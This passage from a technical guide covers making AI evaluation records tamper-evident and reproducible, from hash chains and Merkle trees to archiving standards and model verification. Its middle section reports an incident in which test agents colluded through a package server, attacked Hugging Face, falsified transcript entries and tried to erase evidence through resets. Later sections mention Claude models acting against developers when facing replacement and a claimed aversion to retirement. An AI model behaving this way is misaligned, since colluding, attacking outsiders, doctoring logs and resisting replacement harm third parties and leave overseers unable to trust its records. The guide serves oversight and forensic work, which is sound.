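Careful evaluators are most likely to claim too much at L1, because a dated identifier seems to settle which model ran when outsiders have only the provider's word that the weights stayed the same. The boundary with L0 is also unclear. Zhu and Zhang place both of their campaigns at L0, although the replays in the second campaign requested a dated model name. A reasonable reading is that L1 requires not just a date in the name but a statement from the provider that the identifier will never point to different weights.

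The evidence for L2 is thin, since it comes only from Zhu and Zhang's test of one self-hosted model. They had earlier written that L2 guaranteed exact repetition "by construction", and they withdrew this when the replies in that test still differed. L2 is still useful without exact repetition, because if the evaluator keeps the weights, other people can check that they have the same weights and study them.

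The level matters most when a later result disagrees with the first. Suppose another laboratory tests K-3 in November and gets 40%. At L2, both laboratories can compare hashes and rule out a change in the weights. At L0, they can't tell whether the model changed, the service changed or one of them made a mistake.

### What a hash identifies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit code. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. In the K-3 example, the records of both scorings should include a hash of the transcripts. If the two hashes match, both scorers read the same text, and the seven-point difference must have arisen in the scoring.

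A hash depends on the bytes, not their meaning, so two requests that list the same settings in a different order will have different hashes, although the model may treat them alike. Zhu and Zhang therefore stored two hashes for each request, one of the text as sent and one of a standardised form.

Evaluators can also easily hash their settings instead of the request that was sent. They usually pass the settings to a software library, which writes the request. In one of Zhu and Zhang's trials, the library left out a setting, and none of the 100 replies was usable. A hash of the settings would not have revealed the error, because the settings were correct. The archive of their second campaign held the settings but not the requests as sent. When they later replayed those requests, they could argue that the new ones matched the originals because of how they had built them, but they could not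 check.

No one can rebuild a file from its hash. If an evaluator records the hash of a container image and then deletes the image, the hash can only be used to verify a copy that someone else has. A hash also does not prove who made a file or when. Signatures and timestamps are used for that.

The same limit applies to anything outside the archive. Moreau and Missier treat the BBC's home page on 3 April 2012 as an entity that ended that day, and the next day's page as a different entity at the same address. If an AI agent read the page on 3 April and the harness saved a copy, the copy's hash identifies what the agent received, but it cannot make the address return the same page again or show that another visitor would have seen it. Similarly, sending a served model a request with the same hash does not guarantee the same reply. In Zhu and Zhang's next-day replay, the hashes of all 100 requests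 matched those in the plan, but 22 of the replies differed.

Evaluators can overestimate how much a list of hashes secures. Ma and colleagues define a complete run of their forecasting test by ten components, including the questions, the model, the limits on steps and searches, and the rules for reading answers. They add the hash of the prompt for a second model, which removes search results that contain later information, and conclude that this filter is "itself byte-reproducible". The hash fixes the wording of the prompt, but the filtering model may respond to it differently next year, and the search engine may return different pages. To find out what the filter let through in a particular run, an investigator needs the search results that the harness saved at the time.

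## Showing that a record is complete and unaltered

A hash stored beside a transcript gives little protection against someone who can change both, because they can edit the transcript and replace the hash with a new one. The evaluator has to keep the hash where that person cannot change it. A large evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts with hundreds of entries each, so it helps to combine the hashes into one and protect that one.

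### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A *hash chain* links the entries of a log in order. The logging software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes entry 40 of a 200-entry transcript, hash 40 changes, and so does every hash after it. A reader with a trustworthy copy of the last hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain. The same check reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the middle or reordered them.

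The end of the chain is less secure. Removing the last thirty entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Someone with full access to the log can also change entry 40 and recompute everything after it. To make both detectable, the harness can send its latest hash to a separate machine every minute or so and write a closing entry when the run ends. An intruder can then rewrite only the entries logged since the last hash was sent without detection, and a log without a closing entry is visibly unfinished.

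To check one early entry in a chain, a reader has to work through all the later ones. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. The software hashes every transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the *root*, is left. With four transcripts, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root = H(P ‖ Q)
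                /               \
       P = H(A ‖ B)          Q = H(C ‖ D)
        /       \             /       \
       A         B           C         D
       |         |           |         |
  transcript 1   2           3         4
```

To prove that transcript 3 belongs to the archive, the archivist supplies the transcript and the hashes D and P. The reader hashes the transcript to get C, combines it with D to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. An archive of 1,024 (2¹⁰) transcripts has ten levels, so the proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes. For a million transcripts, it needs twenty hashes.

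The reader does not have to see the other 1,023 transcripts. If the test tasks have to stay secret, an evaluator can publish the root immediately and later release single transcripts that anyone can check. However, an outsider can guess the contents of very short files. If a file contains only the word "pass" or "fail", they can hash both words and see which one matches. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random value to each file before hashing it.

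A Merkle tree doesn't show whether any transcripts were left out of it. An evaluator who ran 1,100 tasks but included only 1,024 transcripts in the tree can still give a valid proof for each of the 1,024. If the evaluator had made a tamper-evident list of all planned runs before starting, a reviewer could compare it with the tree and see that 76 were missing.

### Timestamps and public logs

A root has no date, so the evaluator can send it to a timestamping authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the two together with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key, and the authority never sees the transcripts. RFC 3161, the internet standard for this procedure, was published in 2001.

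A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older. To show that a log is not older than its stated date, the harness can write something unpredictable into the first entry, such as a number that a public randomness service published that morning. The log must then have been completed between the number's publication and the timestamp. A dishonest timestamping authority could still backdate its signature, so using two authorities or a public log is sensible for an important record.

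Anyone can read a *public append-only log*, and its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without being caught. The best-known examples record the certificates that identify websites, so a fraudulent certificate leaves a public trace. The log is a growing Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs its root. Someone who saved yesterday's root can ask for a short proof that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator might show different trees to different people, so independent observers compare the roots they receive.

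A root takes up only 32 bytes, which is a negligible burden for an evaluator. The log can also expose selective reporting. If a laboratory registers each run as it starts and then publishes only the tenth, readers can see that there were nine others. The log would not reveal a run that the laboratory did not register.

All of these methods can show that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that it was true when it was written. If a harness logs a false tool result, the hash chain will preserve the false result.

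### The record of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a known weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

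OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they are unusually open about the quality of their evidence.

The investigators could not question the model that ran about 95% of the agents, an internal research model called HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They had to rely on records: a copy of the agents' main message board, which held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

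OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the last serious attack on Hugging Face. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator permissions on machines that ran the server, which would have made it fairly easy to change old messages. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages, but none that had succeeded. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had sent the board's root to a public log each evening, Wijk and colleagues could have checked whether messages written before the agents gained those permissions had been altered.

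By the end of 13 July, some agents had posted 19 public keys and signed 429 messages, under 1% of all messages. A valid signature links a message to whoever holds the key, which helps to expose impostors, but the message may still be false.

Agents had also falsified some entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators saw only small-scale tests, but they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. Sealing the transcripts afterwards would not have corrected those entries. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that transcripts from a potentially hostile agent should count as untrusted input, and that developers should protect the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, a component the agent cannot alter should record what the tools actually did and sign each entry with a key the agent never holds.

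Rein also notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, because current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. This is some reassurance about the July transcripts, but it is a poor basis for designing a logging system that has to work for later models.

### Estimating how much is missing

OpenAI itself chose the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators tested the collection's coverage by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages, traced a quarter of them, and concluded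 that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the old one. The selection rule was simple this time. The set contained the ExploitGym transcripts of the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address. The investigators drew 100 new messages, again leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the exact action that wrote each one:

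| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

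The rows add up to 101, but the report's text gives 93 exact matches, six partial matches and one failure, for a total of 100. One of the small categories is probably too high by one, which hardly affects the estimate.

The two erased messages show how a record can lose entries without anyone deleting them. The agents worked in containers that sometimes reverted to an earlier state, which removed the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's working memory but left its messages on the board. The same agent sent both erased messages, and its later reasoning mentions messages that it did not remember sending.

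From these results, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. One standard formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With 93 of 100, the range is about 86% to 97%. If the search had found 91, it would be about 84% to 95%. To get within two percentage points either way, the investigators would have needed about 625 messages. They also estimated the loss from resets by a separate method and got 3% to 4% of activity, which fits the sample.

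The investigators believe that agents with transcripts in the collection produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. They traced 99 of the 100 sampled messages to such agents. The Wilson interval for 99 of 100 starts at 94.6%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

These intervals do not account for some errors. The AI agent that did the tracing had instructions to retry with creative methods whenever it failed, which reduces missed matches but makes false ones more likely. The estimate also covers only messages on the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere, including through outside services, though the investigators' searches suggest that this was a small minority of the relevant traffic.

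If 10% of the activity is missing at random, there is a 10% chance that the transcripts omit the worst thing any agent did. But the missing activity may not be random. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase what they had done. The investigators found no sign that this worked, but a successful attempt might have removed its own evidence.

The method works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Evaluators can create such a pair for an ordinary run by storing the tool server's log, or the provider's list of request IDs, separately from the transcripts. They can then check whether each item in a random sample from one record appears in the other.

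### Rebuilding the times

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent had made a discovery first or which agent had answered which.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the time of each entry from the times an agent happened to see, for example in the output of a date command or a web server's reply. They spaced the entries evenly between two such readings. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, twenty entries later, 10:10, they would place the fifth entry at 10:02:30. If one of the twenty was a command that ran for eight minutes, the estimate may be wrong by several minutes.

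To test the method, they hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy because readings tend to occur in clusters, where they are easy to estimate.

OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were clock readings, which were correct within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and their estimated times were correct within a few minutes. This accuracy is enough to describe the attack hour by hour, but ten cases can't show how often the method makes large errors, and the investigators accept that some times may be wrong by hours. A harness that records the time of every event makes this work unnecessary.

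### Who controlled the evidence

An intact record can still be misleading if an interested party decides which parts outsiders see. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, lists the main criticisms of the investigation. The investigators had only six days on site. OpenAI restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face, excluding the earlier break-in to its own network and the events after the attack came to light. They could not use the model mainly responsible, and about 10% of the logs were missing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn concludes that a regulator needs the power to compel companies to hand over evidence.

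The 10% figure probably comes from the coverage estimate. If so, it refers to message board activity missing from the transcripts. The investigators attribute these gaps to resets and to transcripts that end early, and they did not find that OpenAI discarded 10% of its logs. Accounts also differ on the dates of the period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, whereas the investigators say it began on 26 June, although nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later.

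The investigators' own account of their terms supports much of the criticism. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had been adequate, and whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could ask for data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had over 100, so readers get some of this evidence only in paraphrase. It also removed part of the method for estimating losses from resets, so outsiders cannot recompute the 3% to 4% estimate.

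The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. The investigators write that OpenAI answered their questions openly and twice extended a planned two-day visit. They also admit a conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their claims.

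The critics are right that this falls well short of an accident investigation. The investigators could test whether the transcripts covered the activity on the board, and their doubts about the first set led OpenAI to provide a much better one, but they could not have required it to do so. They saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, but they had to rely on its assurance that it had not. If OpenAI had deposited the root of each day's logs with an outside party at the time, the investigators could have checked that every transcript they received matched the original log.

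The volume of the record was another weakness. Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis ran to over a thousand pages. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Kahn quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, as saying that the analysis was often "missing key details" or wrong. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

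### Checking which model produced the text

An unaltered transcript may still not come from the model it names. The provider could have served a cheaper, compressed version under the same name, or someone could have written the transcript by hand. Researchers have developed several ways to check, which vary greatly in the resources they require. The published figures below date from 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date.

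Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In *remote attestation*, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the software also hashes the weights, the prompt and the reply, and the chip signs those hashes too, a reader can check that these weights produced this reply without seeing the weights. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that running in the protected area slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%.

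The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, but this does little to protect an evaluator who suspects the provider, because the provider usually has that access or can get it.

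A *cryptographic proof* avoids the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. For each reply, it then computes a short proof that the committed weights give this result for this input. Anyone can check the proof, and a *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about the weights. However, proofs are slow to compute. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters was under 200 kilobytes but took just under 15 minutes to produce, while the model itself needs a fraction of a second for the same computation. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and an agent's transcript may run to millions of tokens, so at that speed nobody could prove a whole agent evaluation. A provider might still prove a few short replies that an important claim depends on.

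The cheapest check after the fact is to run the claimed model over the stored text and see whether it fits. The model does not write anything new. It computes the probability of each token given everything before it, and it can do this for many tokens at once, so the check is much faster than the original run. Numerical noise rules out an exact match, but it changes most probabilities very little. The checker can therefore compare the claimed model with a suspected substitute by adding up the differences over the whole text:

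S = Σ [ln p_claimed(tokenᵢ) − ln p_substitute(tokenᵢ)]

If the claimed model fits better by 0.05 per token on average, S is 10 after 200 tokens, and the text is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the claimed model. If the substitute is a lightly compressed copy and the average difference is only 0.001, reaching the same likelihood ratio takes 10,000 tokens. The difference must also exceed the noise, which the checker can measure by running the genuine model on several machines.

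Providers can make the check more sensitive by saving a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity during the run. The fingerprint in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 megabytes for a million-token transcript. A checker recomputes the activity and accepts small deviations from the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, but a provider who knows the tolerance might find a change small enough to pass.

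Comparing probabilities can show that the claimed model could plausibly have written the text, but not that it did so in the recorded run. Someone with access to the model could generate a hundred replies and archive the most convenient one, and every token would pass the check. None of the three methods covers tool results, so the harness has to seal those separately. Recomputation also needs the weights, which only the provider has if the model is closed. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, HPIM still exists in encrypted form, so OpenAI could in principle run this check on the July transcripts, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the result.

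## Storing records, models and environments for years, and controlling access

Hashes and timestamps are useful only if the record still exists, later readers can understand the files, and the holder allows access to them. Disks fail within years, old software stops running, and many evaluation records contain material that nobody should publish.

### The OAIS reference model

Many digital archives organise their work around the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). Dublin Core, which sets standards for describing documents and data, traces it to the early 1990s, when space agencies recognised that mission data posed the same long-term problems as other scientific and cultural records. Their standards committee, the CCSDS, published the first edition in 2002. The current third edition, published in December 2024, is identical to the international standard ISO 14721:2025. "Open" describes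 how the committee developed the model, so an OAIS archive can be closed to the public.

ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025) defines an OAIS as a system of hardware, software, information and procedures, run by an organisation that has accepted responsibility for preserving information and making it available to a *Designated Community*. The choice of community determines how much the archive has to explain. Researchers who use the Inspect harness today know that a "sample" in its logs is one test item. A lawyer or historian in 2045 probably won't, so an archive meant to serve them has to include an explanation.

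OAIS calls such explanations *Representation Information*, and they may need explaining in turn. For example, an Inspect log is a compressed archive of JSON files, JSON is a way of arranging text, and Unicode assigns a number to each character of the text. The archive can stop adding explanations once the community already knows the rest.

Readers also need reasons to trust a file, which OAIS groups under *Preservation Description Information*. In this invented example, a laboratory has given 1,000 tasks to a model called K-4:

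| Part of the OAIS model | What a later reader learns from it | Entry for the K-4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Representation Information | How to read the files | Description of the log format; meaning of each score |
| Reference | Which run this is | A permanent identifier |
| Context | Why the run exists and what belongs with it | Second of three runs before K-4's release |
| Provenance | Where the files came from and who has held them | Graph of the run and its scorings; list of custodians |
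| Fixity | Whether the files have changed | SHA-256 hash of each file |
| Access Rights | Who may read what | Transcripts open from 2029; 14 of them closed |

The third edition also introduced the *Preservation Objective*, a specific thing that users should be able to do with the material. For K-4, the objective might be that an outside researcher can recompute every score without the laboratory's help, which the archive can test by asking one to try. ISO (2025) added the same idea to ISO 16363, the companion standard for auditing archives.

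Files pass through an OAIS archive in three kinds of package. The laboratory hands over a *submission package*, which might hold the logs, the scorer and a short description. Archivists check it, ask for whatever is missing, and add identifiers, hashes and access rules. They keep the result as the *archival package*. When someone asks for the run, the archivists prepare a *dissemination package*, which might hold twelve transcripts without the expected answers.

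Because archivists remove material for some readers, a dissemination package may have different hashes from the archival package. Archivists should therefore record its source and what they removed in the dissemination package. Otherwise, two researchers with different versions could each think the other's was forged.

### One run in a bag

OAIS does not prescribe a file layout. Archives often use BagIt, a simple format that the Library of Congress and the California Digital Library developed and that became an internet specification, RFC 8493, in 2018. A *bag* is an ordinary folder with a few text files that describe its contents:

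```
K4-run-2/
  bagit.txt                  BagIt version and text encoding
  bag-info.txt               who made the bag, when, and what it holds
  manifest-sha256.txt        hashes of everything under data/
  tagmanifest-sha256.txt     hashes of the files above
  data/
    run.eval                 the harness log with all transcripts
    scorer.py
    image.tar                the container image
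    README.txt               how to read the rest
```

Each line of the manifest gives a hash and a file path (these hashes are shortened):

```
7c1e90...04aa  data/run.eval
e2b85d...91f3  data/scorer.py
05fa3c...c7d8  data/image.tar
b96140...2e5b  data/README.txt
```

A program can compare the folder with the manifest and report damaged, missing and unlisted files. The laboratory should also send the hash of the manifest to an outside party, because an intruder could replace the manifest too.

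A manifest describes the files at one moment. For what happens to them afterwards, archives commonly use PREMIS, a standard vocabulary that the Library of Congress maintains. It describes objects, events, agents and rights. As in PROV, an agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. The history of the K-4 bag might look like this:

| Date | Event type | Object | Agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
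| 20 Sept 2026 | Ingestion | Whole bag | Archivist | Accepted; three copies made |
| 20 Sept 2027 | Fixity check | All copies | Checking program 2.0 | Passed |
| 21 Sept 2028 | Fixity check | Copy B | Checking program 2.0 | Failed: `run.eval` has the wrong hash |
| 21 Sept 2028 | Replication | Copy B | Archivist | `run.eval` replaced from copy A and checked again |
| 2 March 2031 | Migration | `run.eval` | Converter 3.1 | `run.json` created; original kept |

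A *fixity check* hashes the stored file again and compares the result with the manifest. A failed check reveals the damage but cannot repair it, so the archive needs another copy. Suppose an archive keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of going bad in any year. If nobody checks for ten years, each copy has a 9.6% chance of being bad (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the chance that all three are bad is about 1 in 1,100. If staff check and repair the copies every year, they lose the file only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of that over ten years is about 1 in 100,000.

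Stored copies may not be independent of each other. Three copies in one cloud account can all be lost if someone closes the account or steals the password. Copies held by different organisations, under different passwords, are safer.

*Format migration* means converting a file before the software that reads it goes out of use. The converted file has a new hash, so the old one can't be used to check that its content is intact. The migration entry links the two files, and the archive should keep the original in case the converter made a mistake. For example, many programs read every number in a JSON file as a floating-point number, which can alter whole numbers above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). A long request ID may then come out with different final digits, which is easy to miss. The archivist can check that both files have the same number of tasks and events, and that all text and IDs match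 exactly.

### What keeping the model adds

If K-4's 1,000 transcripts average five million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they take up

1,000 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 20 GB

If K-4 has one trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, its weights take up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 TB

The model is a hundred times larger than the record of this evaluation, but it fits on a single hard disk. The developer needs to store it only once, however many evaluations it has gone through.

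With the weights, an investigator can run K-4 again on a task it tried only once, study the model's internal activity, and check whether it could plausibly have written a disputed transcript. The weights do not replace the transcripts.

Running the model is much more expensive than storing it. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, three copies of K-4 cost $120 a month. Running it at 16 bits takes at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights, before counting the memory for conversations. At $2 an hour per GPU, they cost about $36,500 a month. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) likewise explains that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number.

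Researchers don't need a model to run all the time. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a reader proposed restarting old models from time to time. Another objected that this would have most of the costs of continuous service. Someone replied that most of the cost probably comes from serving millions of users, so one run a month would need very little computing power, unless the old software was hard to install. At the prices above, a week with K-4 would cost $8,400 in GPU time, which is affordable for an important investigation.

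The software may well be harder to archive than the weights. The archive needs the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the template that marks who is speaking, the serving program, and compatible versions of the kernels and drivers. For a commercial service, it also needs any hidden instructions and filters the provider added. Even then, results may depend on the machine. Tonkin and Tourte cite work by Gundersen and colleagues, who found that the same machine-learning experiment was likely to give significantly different results on different cloud platforms.

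Mistakes in reviving a model can be hard to spot, because a model with a slightly wrong template usually still writes fluent text. Before retiring a model, the developer can store a few hundred prompts with fixed answers, along with the token probabilities the working model gives those answers. Whoever revives the model can then recompute the probabilities. If they differ by more than ordinary numerical noise, something in the setup is wrong.

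### What developers promise about retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, but that practical ways to keep some access to old models had yet to be found. According to The Decoder, Anthropic repeated the pledge for deployed models in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

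Anthropic also had reasons other than research. It had found that some Claude models in fictional test scenarios acted against their developers' intentions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also cited users' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the models' welfare. Under the same commitments, Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and stores the transcripts with its own analysis in a *post-deployment report*. A later investigator could use the report to learn how people used the model, though a model's answers about itself are weak evidence.

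Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights leaves gaps for anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation. It does not mention serving software, and it gives outsiders no right to use the weights. It lasts only as long as the company does, and Anthropic has not promised to deposit a copy elsewhere. The pledge also might not cover an experimental version that evaluators tested ahead of a model's release, if that version was never itself released or in significant internal use.

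Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the main exception to the lack of access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, through the programming interface (API) that evaluators use. It intends to grant these requests liberally, but it chose this model partly for its popularity and did not promise the same for others. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that when other models are retired, Anthropic normally keeps the weights internally and the public loses access.

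Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had been retired by early December 2026, after about 12 to 14 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's managed version of Claude have their own retirement dates, so an evaluator who has lost access to a model should check there too. The serving software may differ, so the record should name the platform.

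OpenAI gives longer notice, with at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Previews may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's deprecation policy does not commit it to preserving weights. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date by arranging it with the sales team. GPT-4.1, which Zhu and Zhang used in their comparison of providers, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

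A company can also remove a model from one product before another. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, where its versions are due to end in January 2027. Until then, evaluators can still send requests to GPT-4o through the API, but they cannot repeat a study in which people talked to it in ChatGPT.

Developers also change the services around their models. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets a temperature or either of two related sampling controls. An archived request may therefore fail even though the model is still in service, so the record should include the API version. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service and a feature for storing customers' prompts on its servers to close on 30 November 2026. An evaluator who kept results only in that service had to export them before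 then, and a log that contains only the ID of a stored prompt may now be impossible to interpret.

Provider documentation needs archiving too. On Anthropic's page, an announcement from August 2025 recommends replacing an older model with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out more than a year later. Anthropic must have updated the recommendation since, so the page does not show what customers read at the time.

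Some critics object to retirement itself. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that this aversion affects how well later models are aligned. The essay is unfinished, and the group had not reviewed it. Stored weights alone would not meet this objection, and they are not enough for evaluators either.

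Open-weights models avoid most of these problems because anyone can keep a copy. Tonkin and Tourte report that researchers who depend on proprietary models complained about unexplained changes and were likely to move to open ones. Safety evaluators often can't switch, because they need to test the closed models that people use. They can at least use the notice period, since sixty days are enough to repeat the tasks an important claim depends on, or to run an old judge and its successor on the same transcripts.

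### Environments, and where replay fails

An agent's record is easier to interpret if a later researcher can also inspect the system in which the agent worked. For a sandbox, that means storing the container image. The build recipe is useful documentation but a poor substitute, because it usually downloads software during the build. Two years later, it may fetch newer versions or fail because a download is no longer available.

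Even a complete image depends on the host machine's operating-system kernel and on a compatible processor or an emulator. Its security certificates may also have expired, which stops programs from connecting even to a test server in the same sandbox. Setting the sandbox's clock to the original date often solves this, and it also keeps a task such as "find last week's failed payments" meaningful.

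Archives generally save websites in the WARC format, which stores each request with the server's complete response. Replay software can then show the saved page in a browser. This works well for fixed text and images, but many modern pages load content through further requests. During replay, a search box, a login form or a script that puts the current time into an address will send requests that have no saved response.

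The cheapest method is to record every tool call with its response and return that response when the same call occurs again. The lookup must include everything that can affect the response, because a lookup by prompt alone can return an old reply after a setting changes. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, stored about 17,800 model calls by model and prompt. An early version of the software limited replies to five tokens, which was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but cut off one of the models that had to write a paragraph. After raising the limit to 300, Ballı labelled the new replies separately so that the software would not return the truncated ones.

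The state of the environment matters as well. If an agent lists the files in a folder, deletes one and lists them again, the same command should give two different results. A table that stores one response per command will wrongly return the same list both times.

Recorded responses are enough to replay the original actions, and so to check whether a scorer or a monitoring program works as described. They cease to be enough when a new agent does something different. Suppose that the archived agent searched for "Harlow bridge closure", and a new one searches for "when did Harlow bridge close". The recording has no response to the second search. The harness then has four options, all with drawbacks:

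- It can return an error. The agent may conclude that the search engine is broken and change its plan.
- It can return the closest recorded response. The agent may then receive a page that its search would not have found.
- It can have a language model invent a response. The run continues, but partly in a fictional environment.
- It can query the live internet. The agent then sees material from two different dates.

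When a run used for measurement goes outside the recording, it is usually best to stop the run and record the gap. But evaluators should not calculate a score from only the runs that stayed within the recording. If 40 of 100 new runs do so, those 40 behaved most like the original agent, and their pass rate may be a poor guide to how the other 60 would have done.

A working simulator avoids this problem because it can compute a response to an action that nobody took before, which is a good reason to archive the simulator of a test such as *OptionWorld* with its recorded responses. The live internet has no equivalent simulator, so a researcher who wants to study new behaviour in the old environment has to accept a narrower test.

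### What can go wrong when records are public

A transcript may contain a working method for breaking into a system or instructions for making a dangerous substance. Publishing it as evidence that a model is dangerous could help someone cause the harm the evaluators wanted to prevent. Removing the key steps reduces the risk, but readers then can't check whether the method would have worked.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as hidden instructions, unreleased models and the full text of a model's reasoning. Withholding material for this reason is sometimes reasonable, but developers sometimes use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. An outside reviewer who has seen the full record can judge whether a deletion protects a real secret.

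Personal data can enter the records through human participants or through files and websites that the agent opened. Replacing names is often not enough, because a job, a town and an unusual illness may together identify someone. Rahman based the test cases on a public database of consumer complaints to a US agency, and withheld the raw text. The cleaned data contain 713 rows for 720 planned calls, so readers can see that seven rows are missing.

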